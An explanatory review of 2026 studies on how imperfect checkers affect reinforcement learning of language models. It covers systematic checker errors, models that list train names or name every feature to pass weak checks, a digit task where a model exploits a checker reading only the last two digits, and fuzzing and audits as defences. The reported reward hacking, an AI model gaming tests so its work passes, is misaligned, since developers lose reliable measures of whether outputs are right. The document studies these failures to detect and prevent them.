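Training may seem to tolerate checker errors partly because some experiments leave little room for a bad checker to lower the score. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are random, so the model can't have reached 0.781 by learning from which programs were right. The choice of checker could therefore change the score by only about 0.11.

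### Errors that training can reinforce

A wrong output that earns a reward by chance will usually fail the next time, so training doesn't keep reinforcing any particular mistake. A checker with a systematic error rewards the same kind of wrong output every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding chosen errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. The two models they trained started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker.

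| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors in one direction, at 20% or 50% | Slower, with a mostly similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in one common notation | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower at first, then improvement |
| Accepts answers within a set distance of the right one | Stalls below the normal score |
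| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | Stalls below the normal score |
| Accepts any answer naming a programming language | Collapses to nearly zero |

The false negatives did limited harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other wrote text that the language detector misclassified. A model can't avoid false negatives if the checker rejects every right answer in a subject, because it then has no rewarded right answers to learn from.

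The last two errors each reward a single word, but with very different results. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the name of the programming language, compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. The polite word had little effect on the calculation that followed, while the language name came with a habit of writing code that the model couldn't run and then making up its output.

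Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. They compute every rollout's advantage using the exact checker, then average it over the rollouts that contain the pattern. If one rollout in a group of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A pattern found in the correct rollout and one incorrect rollout then has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a pattern found only in incorrect rollouts has −0.58.

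When the checker rewarded a common pattern, training collapsed if the pattern's conditional advantage was negative and usually stalled if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One version accepted answers within a set distance on either side of the right one. Accepting answers on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed but produced worse final models, probably because training pushed their answers steadily in one direction. This is a reason to keep the tolerance small when comparing a solver's objective value with a reference, although this experiment's tolerances, 10% and 100%, were far looser than those in the optimisation studies.

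Using the exact checker for one step in ten mostly eliminated the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. A developer with a slow but reliable checker could therefore use it for some of the updates and a faster one for the rest, provided the faster one isn't too misleading.

### A rule that only lists the cases

These errors were artificial, but in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in an ordinary check of outcomes. In each task, the model reads a description of some trains and their cars, including which trains go east. It has to write a general logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

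The outcome check runs the rule on the given trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. A model can pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name, which doesn't explain why they are eastbound. Some outputs were plain lists of this kind, while others put the list in the form of a rule, with conditions that referred to individual cars.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars but leave their properties unchanged, then run the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it.

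| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Accuracy on the 250 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 1% to 7% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts had probably been trained this way (OpenAI doesn't publish the details), but some RLVR-trained models took none. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts either, because GPT-4o failed almost all the hard tasks without listing cases.

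Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the outcome check as its reward and one with the renaming check. Under the outcome check, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The outcome score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero. They ran the experiment only once with each reward.

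The same idea could work for other structured outputs. A program could run a query on a database with different rows, or solve a formulation with different numbers. Changing the bag's limit from 7 to 6, for example, exposed the missing limit on copies. The program usually needs a reference query or formulation to get the right answer for the changed data.

### Training on a leaky test suite

False positives don't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on the same 250 Python tasks with two test suites. The leaky suite was MBPP's original, with about three tests per task, and the repaired suite had about 105 per task. Zhang specified the main comparison, and the largest loss that would count as harmless, before running it. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained five times with each suite, for 400 steps per run with groups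 of eight.

The model trained on the leaky suite earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the model trained on the repaired suite, but did almost as well on new tasks. It trailed there by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval for the gap from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper bound for the gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance.

Training improved the model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks under either suite, which limited how large the gap could be. A loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of that gain.

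The leaky suite rewarded some wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed it, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only about 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, so the repaired suite makes errors too.

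The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors but didn't teach the model to seek them out. This is probably because each weak test suite accepted different mistakes, so no single habit would earn rewards across many tasks. By contrast, listing the cases works on every train problem.

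Two other small models gave broadly similar results, and runs of 800 steps showed no increase in these errors. But for one of these models, the longer test would probably have missed a four-point rise. The study can't rule out exploitation by larger models.

A developer can find most of the gaps in the tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training.

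### Explanations that name everything

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the true score exactly, then trained models with worse checkers. In this task, a security policy allows or blocks a software agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model explains each decision by naming the features responsible.

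Suppose the policy uses ten features of an action and blocks it only because the data is secret and the address is outside. Those two features form the *minimal sufficient reason* because together they guarantee the decision whatever the other eight are, and neither is enough alone. The exact reward is the F1 score between the features the model names and the features in that reason. If the model names all ten, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, so its reward is 0.33. A weaker checker that only tests whether the named features guarantee the decision gives this answer a full reward.

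Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
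| Do the named features guarantee the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Language model that reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

With the second and third checkers, the model learned to name more features, and in one run the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The checker whose question was about guarantees gave a final score of 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The gated reward for tool calls in *MATCH* has a similar flaw, since it doesn't penalise extra calls.

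The decision checker, by contrast, failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no differences in reward to learn from.

Misreading each feature at random 15% of the time did about as much damage as the exploited checkers. This is consistent with the studies in which models tolerated 15% noise, because a reward that adds up many checks is exposed to the errors of all of them. Here there were ten features, so the chance of at least one error was $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%$.

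Arunkumar and colleagues find that *optimistic* checkers, which score explanations too high on average, do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking and usable training signal. Ten further runs with the guarantee checker, on different software and two models, all ended below runs trained with the exact reward, seven clearly so. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the causes they tested explains the difference, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

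### A rising reward with falling correctness

The usual training records aren't enough to detect false positives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same outputs and verdicts, one where every accepted output is right and one where some are wrong. Both cases produce identical training records, so no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish them.

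One experiment demonstrates the problem with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that replaces digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits. After GRPO, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The setup favoured exploitation because the prompt supplied the right last two digits and the SFT examples had already taught the model the shortcut.

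One solution is to audit some of the accepted answers. The training program then lowers the probability of the wrong ones, leaving out any part of the update that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. Real audits would make some mistakes, which this test didn't include.

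### Fuzzing a checker before training

*Fuzzing* means testing software with many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers. A program starts from tasks with known answers and generates faulty outputs, such as calls with the wrong tool name. It runs the checker under test and a stricter version on each output and records where they disagree. An output that only the first checker accepts points to a missing test in that checker.

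Ray measured how the false-positive rate for JSON tool calls fell as a deliberately weak checker gained more tests.

| Checks so far | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Plus the tool name | 74.8% |
| Plus the argument values | 37.4% |
| Plus no extra fields | 24.8% |
| Plus no duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Plus nothing except one JSON object | 0% |

The drops are all close to one-eighth or three-eighths, probably because Ray generated eight kinds of fault in roughly equal numbers. They show what each test catches, but not which faults a model would produce. The final 0% applies only to the generated cases.

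Fuzzing should also include correct outputs in unusual forms, since a checker that rejects everything has no false positives. Ray's JSON cases contained no correct calls. When Ray ran the open-source validator jsonschema on 80 of them, it accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of the text. Checkers are often too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths responses in which 38.5% were correct.

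### Are graded rewards easier to exploit?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because every extra term in a reward gives the model something else to exploit. The Tool-N1 study attributed its poor results with partial credit to shortcuts. *ACE-SQL* suggests something similar about choosing database columns, where an exact-match reward improved the choices by 2.7 points and a graded reward by only 0.8. The graded reward also made the full system 1.5 points worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

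Neither study measured exploitation directly, and *ACE-SQL* offers another explanation. It trains column selection and query writing together, and the graded column reward may have produced more frequent updates that crowded out learning to write queries. In a direct test on coding problems, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that partial credit for passing some of the tests made a negligible difference to how much the models ended up hacking.

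Sparse rewards can fail badly too. Models completely exploited the all-or-nothing checks in the digit task, and they did the same with each of *FormaRL*'s two checks when that check was used alone. The exact reward for explanations was graded, and training with it improved the true score.
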